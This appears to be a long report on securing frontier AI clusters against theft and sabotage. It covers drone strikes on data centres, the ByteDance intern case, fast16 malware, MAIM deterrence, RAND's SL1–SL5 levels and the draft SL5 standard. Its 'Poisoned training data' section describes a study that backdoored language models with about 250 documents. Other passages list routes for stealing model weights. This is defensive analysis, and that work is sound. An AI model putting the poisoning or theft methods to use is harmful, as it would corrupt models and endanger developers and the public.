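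Hackers have already entered such utilities. The American Security Project says that Volt Typhoon, the Chinese group that hid behind American home routers, spent ten months inside a small utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, that supplies both electricity and water. In November 2023 Iranian hackers took over a controller at a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, forcing staff to run the system by hand. Both utilities had the kind of equipment that data centres depend on, though neither intrusion stopped a data centre.

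A cluster can also disturb its own power supply. Meta noted that when tens of thousands of GPUs pause or resume together, the site's demand changes by tens of megawatts within moments. The American Security Project warns that attackers who control how work is scheduled could cause swings of more than 100 megawatts, perhaps enough to cause failures elsewhere on the grid. Operators can smooth the swings with batteries and software. An assessor should ask whether they have tested what happens when a whole job stops at once.

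A repair that would otherwise be short can take years if the operator has no replacement part. In 2025 the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large power transformer in the United States at 128 weeks, or almost two and a half years. If the operator kept a spare away from the original, the outage would last only as long as it took to move and connect the spare.

Full duplication, which engineers call 2N, means having a second complete set of power, cooling and computing equipment. Hospitals and banks may consider this worth paying for. An AI laboratory can more easily accept a short power cut, since a training run can resume from a checkpoint. But skipping duplication to save money also leaves the laboratory exposed if someone destroys equipment that takes a year to replace.

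### Gladstone AI's warning

The best-known claim about cheap sabotage comes from Gladstone AI, a consultancy that advises the US government. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) describes a visit in November 2024, with former special forces and intelligence personnel, to a data centre containing a hyperscaler's AI clusters. One of them judged that an attacker could destroy a key component "for under 20k". Elsewhere the report puts the budget at $20,000 to $30,000.

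They then asked the site's head of security how long it would take to get the facility running again. The answer was a year, or six months at the least. Harris and Harris value the facility at $2 billion.

The published version blacks out the component and the method, and names neither the site nor the people quoted. Readers can't check whether the attack would work, whether the site had spare parts, or whether other sites have the same weakness. The budget also covers only an attacker who already has the necessary parts, and it probably leaves out the cost of training people to carry out the attack.

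The repair time is more credible than the price, because it came from someone responsible for the site and is consistent with the long waits for electrical equipment. On RAND's scale, $30,000 is more than a professional opportunist would spend but far less than a crime syndicate could afford.

Harris and Harris also write that simple, cheap additions to the site could block the least expensive versions of the attack. Perrigo reports in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that Edouard Harris told TIME he feared dozens of sites might become "stranded assets" because their owners could not upgrade them to the required level of security. The two statements are compatible, since a site may be able to stop a cheap attack on one component without being able to keep out a determined foreign state.

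The authors also told TIME about an attempted attack on a large American technology company's AI data centre. They had heard from officials and data-centre operators that someone had targeted a specific component. If it had succeeded, the attack would have taken the site offline for months. Perrigo names neither the company nor the component, and the authors had the story second-hand, so it is weak evidence that such attacks happen.

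Harris and Harris worry particularly about parts made in China. They expect that, in a close race to build advanced AI, Chinese suppliers would find reasons to deliver transformers and generators late. A saboteur would then only have to break the equipment, because delays in replacing it would keep the site closed. They also suggest that sabotage could help thieves, because a laboratory whose secure site had been destroyed might have to move its work somewhere less secure.

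### Drone strikes on data centres

On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two AWS data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. Iran was retaliating for a joint American and Israeli military campaign. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it had attacked Amazon for supporting the US military.

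The blasts damaged the buildings and cut the power, and in some places water used to fight the fires caused more damage. AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, groups of data centres with separate power and networks, so that customers' services can keep running if one zone fails. The strikes knocked out two of the UAE region's three zones. In Bahrain, a drone caused damage without hitting the building. AWS reported a nearby strike, while Help Net Security attributes the damage to debris from a drone that had been shot down.

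AWS's recovery forecasts worsened between March and April. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that on 3 March the company expected a prolonged recovery. Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026) reports that by the end of April it expected the work to take several more months. A second zone in Bahrain also failed in April, which took the whole region offline.

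On 15 September AWS announced that it could not restore data stored only in the Bahrain region or only in one of the UAE zones, according to Markovic (2026) in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*. The damage in Bahrain affected several zones, more than AWS had designed the region to withstand. The company planned its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

Most customers had by then resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach. A laboratory with checkpoints on another continent could likewise recover its model. But it would still need somewhere to continue the training, and 100,000 accelerators are much harder to find than a few web servers.

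AWS's zones are close enough together for fast connections, which helps after a fire or a power cut but much less in a war. An assessor should therefore ask for a map showing how far a laboratory's backups are from its main site. Two buildings on the same campus may share a substation and lie within range of the same drones.

Iran later threatened a $30 billion data centre in the UAE that belongs to Stargate, OpenAI's infrastructure project, though Help Net Security notes that the strike did not happen. Data centres have since been attacked in another war. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* describes how Ukrainian drones disabled three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, in October 2026, in retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres. One of the Yandex sites was at Vladimir, according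 to DCD's *Third strike on Yandex data center in Russia*.

All these sites were in countries at war or within reach of one, and they mainly provided ordinary cloud services. The strikes are therefore strong evidence that armed forces will target data centres during a war, but weak evidence about the danger to a training cluster in Indiana. The American Security Project reports that protesters and anti-AI groups have thrown homemade explosives at generators and other equipment outside American data centres.

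### The intern at ByteDance

In October 2024, posts on Chinese social media accused an intern at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, of sabotaging its AI training. They claimed that the sabotage had affected more than 8,000 GPUs and cost tens of millions of dollars.

ByteDance confirmed that an intern on its commercial technology team had maliciously interfered with the training of a research project, and said it had dismissed the intern in August. The company said the interference had not affected its commercial products or its main large language models, and that the figures in the posts were greatly exaggerated. In November, Chinese media reported that ByteDance was suing the former intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology.

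Both public accounts are hard to trust, because the posts were anonymous and a company in ByteDance's position has good reason to play down the damage. ByteDance sued for $1.1 million, which would pay for less than four hours of the cluster's time in the example above. That sum suggests that the loss was closer to ByteDance's version, though the company may have thought that an intern could not pay more.

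The Chinese press also reported that the intern had hidden malicious code in a shared model file. ByteDance's statement did not describe the method. If the reports are right, the intern exploited two weaknesses of AI laboratories: model files can run code, and many researchers share the same machines.

Interns and researchers need to submit jobs and change code, so an ordinary login may give them enough access to disrupt a run. A laboratory can limit the damage by requiring a second person to approve changes to shared training code and preventing one team's account from altering another team's files. It should also keep records of who changed what somewhere researchers can't edit them.

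### fast16 and the wrong answers

The clearest documented case of hidden corruption involves engineering software rather than AI. SentinelOne's *fast16* (April 2026) describes a malicious program from 2005 that made small, systematic changes to the results of high-precision calculations. The security company published its analysis more than 20 years after the program was written.

One part of fast16 spread between Windows computers on the same network, using weak or default administrator passwords. It did not install itself if it found any of 18 common security products. Another part altered certain engineering programs as the computer loaded them into memory.

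Symantec's *Fast16*, an analysis that followed in May, confirmed that two of the targets were LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, programs that simulate events such as car crashes and explosions. The fast16 malware interfered only with simulations of high explosives, and only when the density of a simulated material passed 30 grams per cubic centimetre. Uranium reaches that density only when explosives compress it inside a nuclear weapon.

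Above that point, fast16 lowered the calculated pressure gradually. One version would have reduced it to 1 per cent of the true value by the time the density reached 60. An engineer who tested the software by simulating a car crash would have got the right answer.

Someone who suspected the software might have repeated the calculation on another machine. SentinelOne thinks that fast16 spread through the network partly so that the second machine would give the same wrong answer. A computer on a separate network would have given a different one.

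Nobody knows how much harm fast16 did. Symantec found changes tailored to as many as ten versions of the software. The attackers had apparently added the changes for one older version after those for a newer one. The victims may have noticed strange results and gone back to the older version, which the attackers then targeted too. If so, fast16 wasted the victims' time even though they noticed its effects.

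The origin of fast16 is also uncertain. Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* treats Iran as the likely target and the United States or Israel as the likely author. In a leaked list, the US National Security Agency told its hackers to ignore fast16 if they came across it, which suggests that the agency knew about the program but doesn't prove that the agency wrote it.

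Two security companies have analysed the program, so there is little doubt about what it was built to do. Whether the same approach would work against AI training is much less certain. Nuclear engineers can compare a simulation with physical laws and earlier experiments, but AI researchers often don't know exactly how good the next model should be, so a small loss of quality might be easier to hide. But training can correct some small errors by itself, and researchers watch the model's progress closely.

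The remedy for fast16 would help here too. Google's Gemini team repeated calculations to find chips that were making silent errors, and a laboratory could do the same on machines that an intruder in the main cluster could not reach. Suppose that a training step takes ten seconds and the laboratory repeats one step in 1,000, chosen at random. It would check almost nine steps a day, using about $7,200 of computing. If a saboteur had corrupted 1 per cent of the steps, the chance of catching at least one over 20 days would be:

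1 − 0.99¹⁷³ ≈ 82 per cent.

The check works only if the second system can reproduce a training step that hasn't been tampered with almost exactly. The two systems also need separately built software, or both would repeat the same hidden change. The check can't detect a problem in the data that both systems use.

### Poisoned training data

Someone can corrupt a model without touching the cluster, by placing misleading documents where the developer will collect them. Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this in 2025. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents that taught each model to produce nonsense after a particular phrase.

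About 250 documents were enough to poison models of every size tested, although the largest had learned from more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. They made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training data. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made large models much harder to poison.

The experiment tested a harmless behaviour in models far smaller than today's frontier systems. A more complicated behaviour might need more documents, and the developer's later training might remove it. The attacker would also have to get the documents past the developer's filters. Still, anyone can publish 250 web pages, and guards and locked racks don't protect against this kind of sabotage, so the developer should record where each document came from and test the model for hidden triggers.

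### Deterrence by sabotage

Some strategists think the vulnerability of AI clusters could help keep the peace. *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that states will deter one another from racing for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the leader's projects. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI.

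One argument for why states might sabotage AI projects starts with superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than people at almost every intellectual task. A state that built it first might dominate all the others or lose control of it. Rival states would see either outcome as a threat to their survival and would try to disable the project before it succeeded. If every government expects this, none has much to gain from trying to win alone.

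The authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think it already describes the position of the great powers. A state could begin by spying, then use insiders or hackers to secretly damage a training run. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on cooling systems or nearby power plants. It could bomb the data centre after that, but the authors think this would probably be unnecessary.

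#### Would a rival know when to act?

Progress in AI is harder to recognise than a missile launch because it is gradual and mostly happens inside companies. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold has argued that a state could watch a rival's chips, buildings and electricity use and still miss an important advance in algorithms. DeepSeek's efficient models suggest that the size of a laboratory's cluster is an unreliable measure of its progress. A government that misjudged a rival's progress might attack too late, or attack a project that was no threat.

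Hendrycks and a colleague, Adam Khoja, replied to such criticism later in 2025. They argued that deterrence can work without perfect information, and that spies can learn a good deal about what AI companies are doing. The intrusion into OpenAI's staff forum gives this some support. In their view, the clearest danger sign would be a project in which AI systems do most of the research to build their successors. But AI systems may take over that research gradually, and rivals would then disagree about when a project had reached that point.

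#### Would the victim know who did it?

When accidents interrupt a training run dozens of times a day, the laboratory might never realise that someone had also sabotaged it. An attack can't deter a state that mistakes it for an accident. The state might also blame the wrong country, perhaps because a third country wanted to provoke a conflict.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang accept that a victim may struggle to identify the attacker. Secrecy lowers the risk of immediate retaliation, and a state that wants to send a clear message can move to a visible attack. They also want governments to say in advance which projects they would not tolerate and how they would respond. fast16 illustrates the difficulty with secret attacks, because if it did delay a nuclear weapon, it did so by making calculations fail and not by persuading anyone to stop.

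Harris and Harris want better attribution for almost the opposite purpose. Since perfect security is impossible, they recommend defences good enough to show who attacked an American cluster, so that the United States can threaten to retaliate. If that threat worked, China could no longer rely on sabotage to restrain an American project, and MAIM would be a much weaker deterrent.

#### Could it start a war?

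In March 2025, RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr questioned whether Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is comparable to nuclear deterrence. Mutual assured destruction threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM depends on attacking first to prevent a future danger. A government that expected such an attack might hurry to finish its project, or strike the other side's clusters before losing its own.

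The main answer in *Superintelligence Strategy* is to keep the early steps limited. It also recommends building large data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and letting rivals verify what a project is doing. Hendrycks and Khoja add that an unrestrained race could be more dangerous than deterrence with these faults. Whether they are right depends on how likely a race is to end in disaster, and on whether governments could agree on limits without threatening sabotage.

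Iran and Ukraine recently attacked data centres, but they did so in wars that had already begun. Neither case shows how a nuclear power would respond to a peacetime strike on its leading AI laboratory.

#### What if the computing is spread out?

Sabotage becomes harder if a project can continue at other sites. Suppose that a run has 60 days left and uses four equal sites. If one closes and the other three can carry on, the remaining work takes:

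60 ÷ 0.75 = 80 days.

The attack delays the run by 20 days, whereas losing a single site that holds the whole cluster could stop a run for six months or more. To stop a run spread across sites, a rival would have to attack several of them at once, possibly in several countries, and could not be sure of having found them all.

Supporters of MAIM can reply that frontier training still needs enormous sites, which are hard to hide and take years to build. Saboteurs can also cut the fibre links between sites. This argument is fairly strong while only a few sites can train a leading model, but it weakens if better methods reduce the computing required or let distant clusters exchange less data.

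Dispersal also conflicts with protection against theft. The draft SL5 standard would require a laboratory to keep its training in one unconnected building. This would give thieves fewer ways to steal the model's weights, but a saboteur could stop the run by disabling that one building.

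## Judging how much protection a cluster has and how much it needs

Spreading training over several sites makes it harder to stop but gives thieves more places to attack, so whether a laboratory's protection is adequate depends on which attacker and which loss it fears most. RAND's 2024 study provides the most detailed way to judge protection against the theft of weights. It links each class of attacker, OC1 to OC5, to the methods it could use and the level of protection, SL1 to SL5, that should stop it.

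### From methods of attack to levels of protection

RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories. It included a method if there was a known real case, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts said it had happened but the evidence was secret. It then scored how feasible each method was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The table gives one example from each category, with RAND's scores.

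| Category (number of methods) | Example | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code (4) | Finding and using a single zero-day | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromising logins (4) | Deceiving employees | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining the access controls (4) | A flaw in their code | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Going round the main defences (3) | A less secure copy of the data | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
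| Attacks specific to AI (5) | An existing flaw in AI software | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Unusual access to data or networks (3) | Side channels | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Physical access (7) | Planting a portable device | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Suppliers (3) | Equipment and services the laboratory uses | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Human intelligence (5) | Bribery | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

A score is a rough estimate of the chance that one operation succeeds against an average technology company with SL1 protection. An attack counts as a success if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if more steps remain. Several attempts raise the odds. If one operation has a 10 per cent chance and a state tries five times, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

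1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 per cent.

The researchers used the scores to help decide where each defence belongs, placing it in the lowest security level whose matching attacker scores above 1. Even amateurs can deceive employees, so SL1 includes basic training. Side-channel attacks score 1 for attackers up to OC3, so defences against them start at SL4. The table of scores shows at least nine methods that are feasible only for states (eight in RAND's text), including armed break-ins and placing a spy among job applicants. A company that has worried only about criminals may have no defence against any of them.

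To use the framework, an assessor chooses an attacker, goes through every method that scores above 1 for that attacker, and asks what would stop it at this cluster. The levels list defences to look for, and each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| Level | Main additions | Government standard expected |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | A second login step, regular updates, access logs, commercial security tools | The first of four stages in CISA's Zero Trust Maturity Model, on verifying every user and device (SL2 to SL4 each require the next stage) |
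| SL2 | Weights kept only on servers, physical security keys, outside security reviews, rewards for reporting flaws | NIST's framework for secure software development |
| SL3 | Far fewer people with access, software that makes copying hard, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme | NIST SP 800-171, for sensitive but unclassified data |
| SL4 | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, confidential computing, integrity tests for staff | FedRAMP High, for important government cloud services |
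| SL5 | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, mathematically verified key hardware, very few suppliers | The equivalent of protection for top-secret intelligence |

SL3 also calls for two independent layers of security, SL4 for four and SL5 for eight. If each layer failed a quarter of the time, independently of the others, an attacker would get through two layers about 6 per cent of the time, four layers 0.4 per cent (0.25⁴) and eight layers 0.0015 per cent (0.25⁸). But if one administrator's login can switch off all eight layers, a thief only has to steal that login to get past them all.

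RAND's researchers describe these lists as benchmarks rather than a complete standard, so a laboratory can reach a level by other means. In 2024 they wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" because companies would first have to develop some of the measures.

### How far to trust the scores

The scores come from interviews and workshops with about 30 experts (32 according to the study's method chapter, 31 according to its conclusion). Eight were senior security staff from frontier AI companies and six were government specialists. Most of the experts commented on fewer than half of the methods. The researchers showed them draft scores and encouraged them to focus on the ones they thought were wrong, so an unchallenged score may have had little scrutiny. The final scores are the researchers' summary of these opinions, not averages.

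The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers. They disagreed much more about physical attacks, suppliers, spies and the abilities of states, so the scores are least reliable for the attackers that a frontier laboratory has most reason to fear.

Some scores also look out of date. RAND's experts rated breaking through physical hardware security as barely feasible for anyone below OC4. In 2025, the university researchers behind TEE.fail did it with equipment costing under $1,000, though they had unusual expertise and free access to the machine. Finding a zero-day scored 1 for amateurs, but AI has made that easier. Thiergart mentions that by May 2025 someone had used OpenAI's o3 model to find a zero-day in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most servers run. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, RAND's lead researcher, Nevo, expects AI models to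 make attackers with fewer resources increasingly capable.

RAND's researchers gave reasons to think the scores were too low. Many of the national security experts they interviewed said the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public. A state can also reuse its tools against many targets, so a flaw that costs $500,000 to buy may add very little to the cost of its next operation. An assessor should therefore treat a 2024 score as a minimum.

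The experts also disagreed about which defences matter. Some thought limits on outgoing data were extremely useful, while others called them ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. Some insisted that a laboratory could not secure its weights without cutting the number of people who could access them to the low tens. Others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

A simple calculation supports the stricter view. Suppose that each person with access has a 1 per cent chance per year of losing control of their login. With 30 people, the chance of at least one loss is:

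1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26 per cent.

With 900 people, it is over 99.9 per cent. A laboratory can get some of the same benefit without removing anyone's access, by making people use the weights through software that doesn't let them copy the file. One stolen login is then much less likely to be enough to steal the weights.

### Where developers stand

Thiergart estimated in May 2025 that most frontier laboratories were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, though a few of the most advanced might be starting on SL4 and some were much lower. She said that no laboratory had published its level. She knows security staff at several laboratories through the SL5 Task Force, the industry group she co-leads, but she also wants laboratories to do more, and her estimate is now 18 months old. If she was right, most laboratories could probably stop opportunists at the time, but not yet crime syndicates or their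 own employees.

Two other sources are broadly consistent with her estimate. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think most frontier developers may already have the measures in their two lowest levels for protecting insights. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says current best practice at frontier laboratories does not reach SL5. The institute hosts the Task Force, so its assessment is not fully independent.

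Companies' published policies mostly describe what protection a future model would need, and none is evidence that a company has reached a particular level. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 used RAND's levels and recommended up to about SL4, for a model that could fully automate AI research. It said the company's adoption of the measures might depend on whether other companies did the same. Anthropic's safeguards of May 2025 were not meant to stop states or sophisticated insiders. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and cited RAND's statement that SL5 was not yet possible.

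Even when a company makes such a claim, outsiders cannot check it. No independent body tests laboratories against RAND's levels, and a company can't safely publish the details a critic would need. SL4 even requires it to keep sensitive details of how it protects its model weights secret. The American Security Project adds that owners of American data centres seldom report physical intrusions because no rule requires them to.

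Hardware might eventually supply some of the missing proof. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a system from the security company OPAQUE that ties a model's weights to approved machines. If it worked, a customer or regulator could check where the weights were able to run without seeing the other defences. OPAQUE's public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of evidence from real chips, so it shows how the system would work but not whether it resists an attack.

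### What certificates prove

A SOC 2 report contains an accounting firm's opinion on a company's controls. A Type 1 report covers how the controls were designed on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months, and is much better evidence. But the company describes its own system and chooses many of the controls the auditor tests. The report might cover a cloud service and leave out the research network that holds copies of the weights.

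ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing security. A certificate shows that an outside auditor found a working process for identifying risks, choosing controls and correcting failures. The company defines the scope and can accept a risk instead of removing it, so two certified companies may have very different protection.

NIST SP 800-53 is a catalogue of more than 1,000 controls and refinements, but NIST does not certify compliance with it. FedRAMP, the US government's approval programme for cloud services, selects controls from the catalogue and requires an assessment against them. The strictest selection is FedRAMP High. Approval covers a particular service, so a hyperscaler can have it for its government cloud while the service a laboratory rents may not be covered.

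All three help an assessor exclude badly run companies and find out which systems an auditor has examined. The assessor should read the scope description and the list of exceptions, since a logo on a website includes neither. None of the three shows that a cluster could resist a determined state. Microsoft's cloud had passed many such audits before an intruder used a stolen signing key to read government email in 2023.

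### The draft standard for SL5

The SL5 Task Force published its first draft standard in March 2026. The draft concentrates on things that take years to arrange, so that a laboratory could have SL5 protection available by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart and colleagues wrote it as additions to SP 800-53 and left most of the ordinary controls to later versions.

The draft calls for a network with no connection to the outside world. Inside it, separate "weight enclaves" hold the most valuable models and the machines that need direct access to them. Each enclave is a whole group of machines, unlike the protected area inside a processor. Nobody may write and run code interactively in a weight enclave, and every program must pass tests and be cryptographically signed before it runs there. Researchers can experiment more freely elsewhere on the isolated network, but without direct access to the weights.

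The buildings would follow the rules for the rooms where American intelligence agencies handle top-secret material. Windows are forbidden unless safety rules require them. People enter through two interlocking doors, and guards must respond to an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the site stores its material. Racks that process protected models need shielding that weakens radio signals by 100 decibels, which reduces their power by a factor of:

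10^(100 ÷ 10) = 10 billion.

Shielding and unbroken walls are much easier to include in a new building than to add around thousands of working servers.

Securing the chips may take even longer. Accelerators would need to control access to their own memory, encrypt their links to one another and resist physical tampering. Thiergart and colleagues write that memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell still depends partly on the server's processor. Chip makers must include such features before they finalise a design, so a laboratory that requests them once a chip is on sale has to wait for a later generation.

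The draft sets five levels of vetting for staff. Everyone completes a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances. Interviews with the applicant and their references begin at the fourth level. The laboratory repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Only people at the highest level may enter the protected areas unescorted, and at least two must always be present.

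The draft leaves open whether a private company can vet people well enough without government help, and whether encrypted links between distant sites can withstand an attack by a state. It also says that nobody can yet reliably detect poisoned data made by a sophisticated attacker. Another weakness is that the company's own security chief, or a site's security manager, would approve the buildings, so an outsider would have to trust the company's judgement here too.

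The Task Force has begun to test these ideas by building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier laboratories, according to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The mock centres could show how much the rules slow people down, which the draft doesn't estimate.

### Secure data centres for finished models

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes SL5 sites that only run finished models, which is easier to isolate than training them. The design splits the system into strictly separate parts connected by data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. Engineers would check the rules for communication between the parts using formal methods, which are mathematical proofs that a design meets its specification.

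A diode that only lets requests in can't carry stolen weights out. But answers must leave by another path, and a thief would try to hide data in it, so the operator would still have to control how much passes through.

RAND says companies could build such sites now with proven technology. This is more optimistic than its 2024 statement about SL5 but covers a much narrower task. The sites would have limited connections, fixed software and very little physical access, so they would suit national security work and emergency response better than a public chatbot. RAND also recommends starting with detailed designs and prototypes. Until someone builds such a site and tests it with attacks, the claim that it reaches SL5 rests on the quality of the design.

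### What governments require

No American federal rule requires a private AI cluster to reach a particular security level. As of June 2026, data centres were not among the 16 sectors the government designates as critical infrastructure, and no federal rule required background checks for everyone who works in them. The American Security Project adds that the government had not yet produced the standards for high-security AI data centres that its July 2025 AI Action Plan called for.

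NIST has begun the technical work with Guo and Tomlinson's draft, which was open for comments until 25 September 2026. They intend it as groundwork for later guidelines, and companies don't have to follow it. But the law firm Wiley Rein points out in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that federal contracts often make NIST's voluntary guidance compulsory, as they did with SP 800-53. A company that sells to the government may therefore have to follow the finished guidelines.

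NIST is also adapting SP 800-53 to AI systems. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, the project has so far produced a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI. Its guidance for AI developers, which would matter most to a frontier laboratory, is still a proposal. NIST renamed the project in October 2026 after an executive order required federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The new name does not mean that NIST has written controls for more powerful systems.

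Other federal measures do little to fill the gap. Law360's *Trump's AI Cyber Directive Leaves Cos. Guessing At Upside* reports that an executive order on the security of advanced AI depends on developers volunteering their models for testing before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) reported in October that the administration had not published its framework for AI models, so it was unclear which models the framework covered. *US communities face uncertainties as federal data center law expires* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a 2023 law on federal agencies' own data centres was due to expire with no replacement in sight.

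Laws elsewhere impose binding duties, but only general ones. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to adequately protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* describes an Illinois law that will require large frontier developers to protect their weights against theft, tampering and unauthorised access from 1 January 2027. A court or regulator may have to decide what counts as adequate, and might well look to RAND's levels or NIST's guidelines.

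### How much is enough

Supporters of SL5 want laboratories to prepare for it before they need it, because they expect the danger to rise sharply when AI systems can do most AI research. Thiergart argues that rivals would then have a strong reason to steal from or sabotage the leading project, and that even a short interruption might make it lose the lead permanently. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, on the present path, AI will be able to do most AI research before any laboratory reaches SL5.

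The Task Force wants laboratories to be able to adopt SL5 within six months of deciding to, but does not ask every laboratory to adopt it now. They would have to build the walls and order the chips early, but could leave the strictest working rules until later.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that such preparation adds $1 billion to the cost of a site. If a laboratory turns out to need the protection and lacks it, theft or delay costs it $10 billion. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of needing it is above:

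$1 billion ÷ $10 billion = 10 per cent.

If the finished defences would prevent the loss only half the time, the threshold rises to 20 per cent. Supporters and sceptics who agree about the cost can therefore still disagree about whether to build them, because they differ on how likely the danger is and how well the defences would work.

Some of the experts RAND consulted said that no system could significantly hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Others thought that SL3 was already enough against every attacker. Both groups could see SL5 as a waste of money, the first because it would not stop such an operation and the second because it is unnecessary.

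SL5 could also slow research. Engineers often find faults by trying small changes on a running model, and under the draft they would have to test and sign each program first. Thiergart supports SL5 but says that the extreme compartments used in secret government programmes would reduce laboratories' productivity too much. She adds that government clearances take too long, that many technical staff are not US citizens, and that few frontier engineers would move to a remote site. She proposes adapting government methods where possible and inventing new ones where necessary. This is reasonable, but nobody has yet shown that the new methods would catch a well-trained spy.

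Opinions also differ about who should pay. Feldman, Xiao and Dagher argue in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that Washington must treat the security of frontier laboratories as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. That would partly answer the objection about cost, since a company has little reason to pay for protection that mostly benefits the public. Thiergart suggests incentives, such as cheaper power or exemptions from building rules, for companies that reach a certain level of security.

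Neither side has published what evidence would change its mind, but their arguments imply some tests. People who think SL5 is unnecessary should reconsider if a government revealed that a state had stolen weights from a laboratory with SL3 protection. People who think SL5 is hopeless should reconsider if a team with a state's skills spent a year trying to steal a test file from an SL5 prototype and failed. If the same prototype trained models almost as fast as an ordinary cluster, the objection that SL5 slows research would be much weaker.

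Supporters should accept less protection if a laboratory upgraded an existing building within a few months, because their case for starting early depends on that being impossible. They should also reconsider if AI research proved hard to automate. The most useful of these tests require a government's best hackers, and a government would probably keep the results secret.

A laboratory planning a new site has good reason to include the walls, shielding and power filters, because adding them later would be expensive. It has less reason to impose the strictest working rules today, since their benefit is unproven and they would burden researchers immediately.

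### Two invented clusters

Suppose two laboratories are each training an unreleased frontier model. The first rents from a hyperscaler that owns its building, designs its servers and has a SOC 2 report, ISO 27001 certification and FedRAMP High authorization. This laboratory lets 900 employees read the weights. The second rents whole machines from a neocloud in a colocation building. The neocloud has only a SOC 2 report, but the laboratory lets just 30 people read the weights.

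An assessor tests three ways in at each cluster. "Level reached" means the highest level that the evidence supports for that route.

| Cluster | Attacker | Way in | Likely loss | Evidence seen | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler's | Crime syndicate (OC3) | Management controllers | Weights, through control of the servers | All attempts to reach 40 controllers from a training job failed; firmware was current | SL3 |
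| Hyperscaler's | Researcher (OC3) | Copying a checkpoint | Weights | A 125-gigabyte test file left in six hours without an alarm | SL2 |
| Hyperscaler's | State (OC4) | Technician with a hidden device | Encryption keys, then weights | A written policy, but no records of who opened servers | Not shown above SL3 |
| Neocloud's | Opportunist (OC2) | Old monitoring dashboard | Administrator's login, then weights | The dashboard lacked a fix that was 14 months old | SL1 |
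| Neocloud's | Researcher (OC3) | Copying a checkpoint | Weights | Export needed two approvals; an alarm stopped the test file after 2 gigabytes | SL3 |
| Neocloud's | State (OC4) | Landlord's contractor | Encryption keys, then weights | The landlord refused an inspection | Not shown at any level |

A thief can choose the easiest route, so the lowest result sets the limit for the whole cluster. On this evidence, the hyperscaler's cluster reaches at most SL2 and the neocloud's at most SL1. Both ratings cover only the theft of weights, so the assessor would need to examine sabotage separately.

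Both fall well short of what an unreleased frontier model needs. A leading state can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year and might well direct one at such a model, so SL4 is a sensible minimum. If the clusters were only running an open-weight model, the secrecy of its weights would not matter, and the assessor could concentrate on protecting users' data and keeping the service running.

The ranking could also change quickly. The neocloud could update its dashboard in a day, which would close the easiest known way to attack it, while the other laboratory might need months to change how 900 people work. If the landlord then allowed an inspection and passed it, the neocloud's cluster could become the safer of the two.

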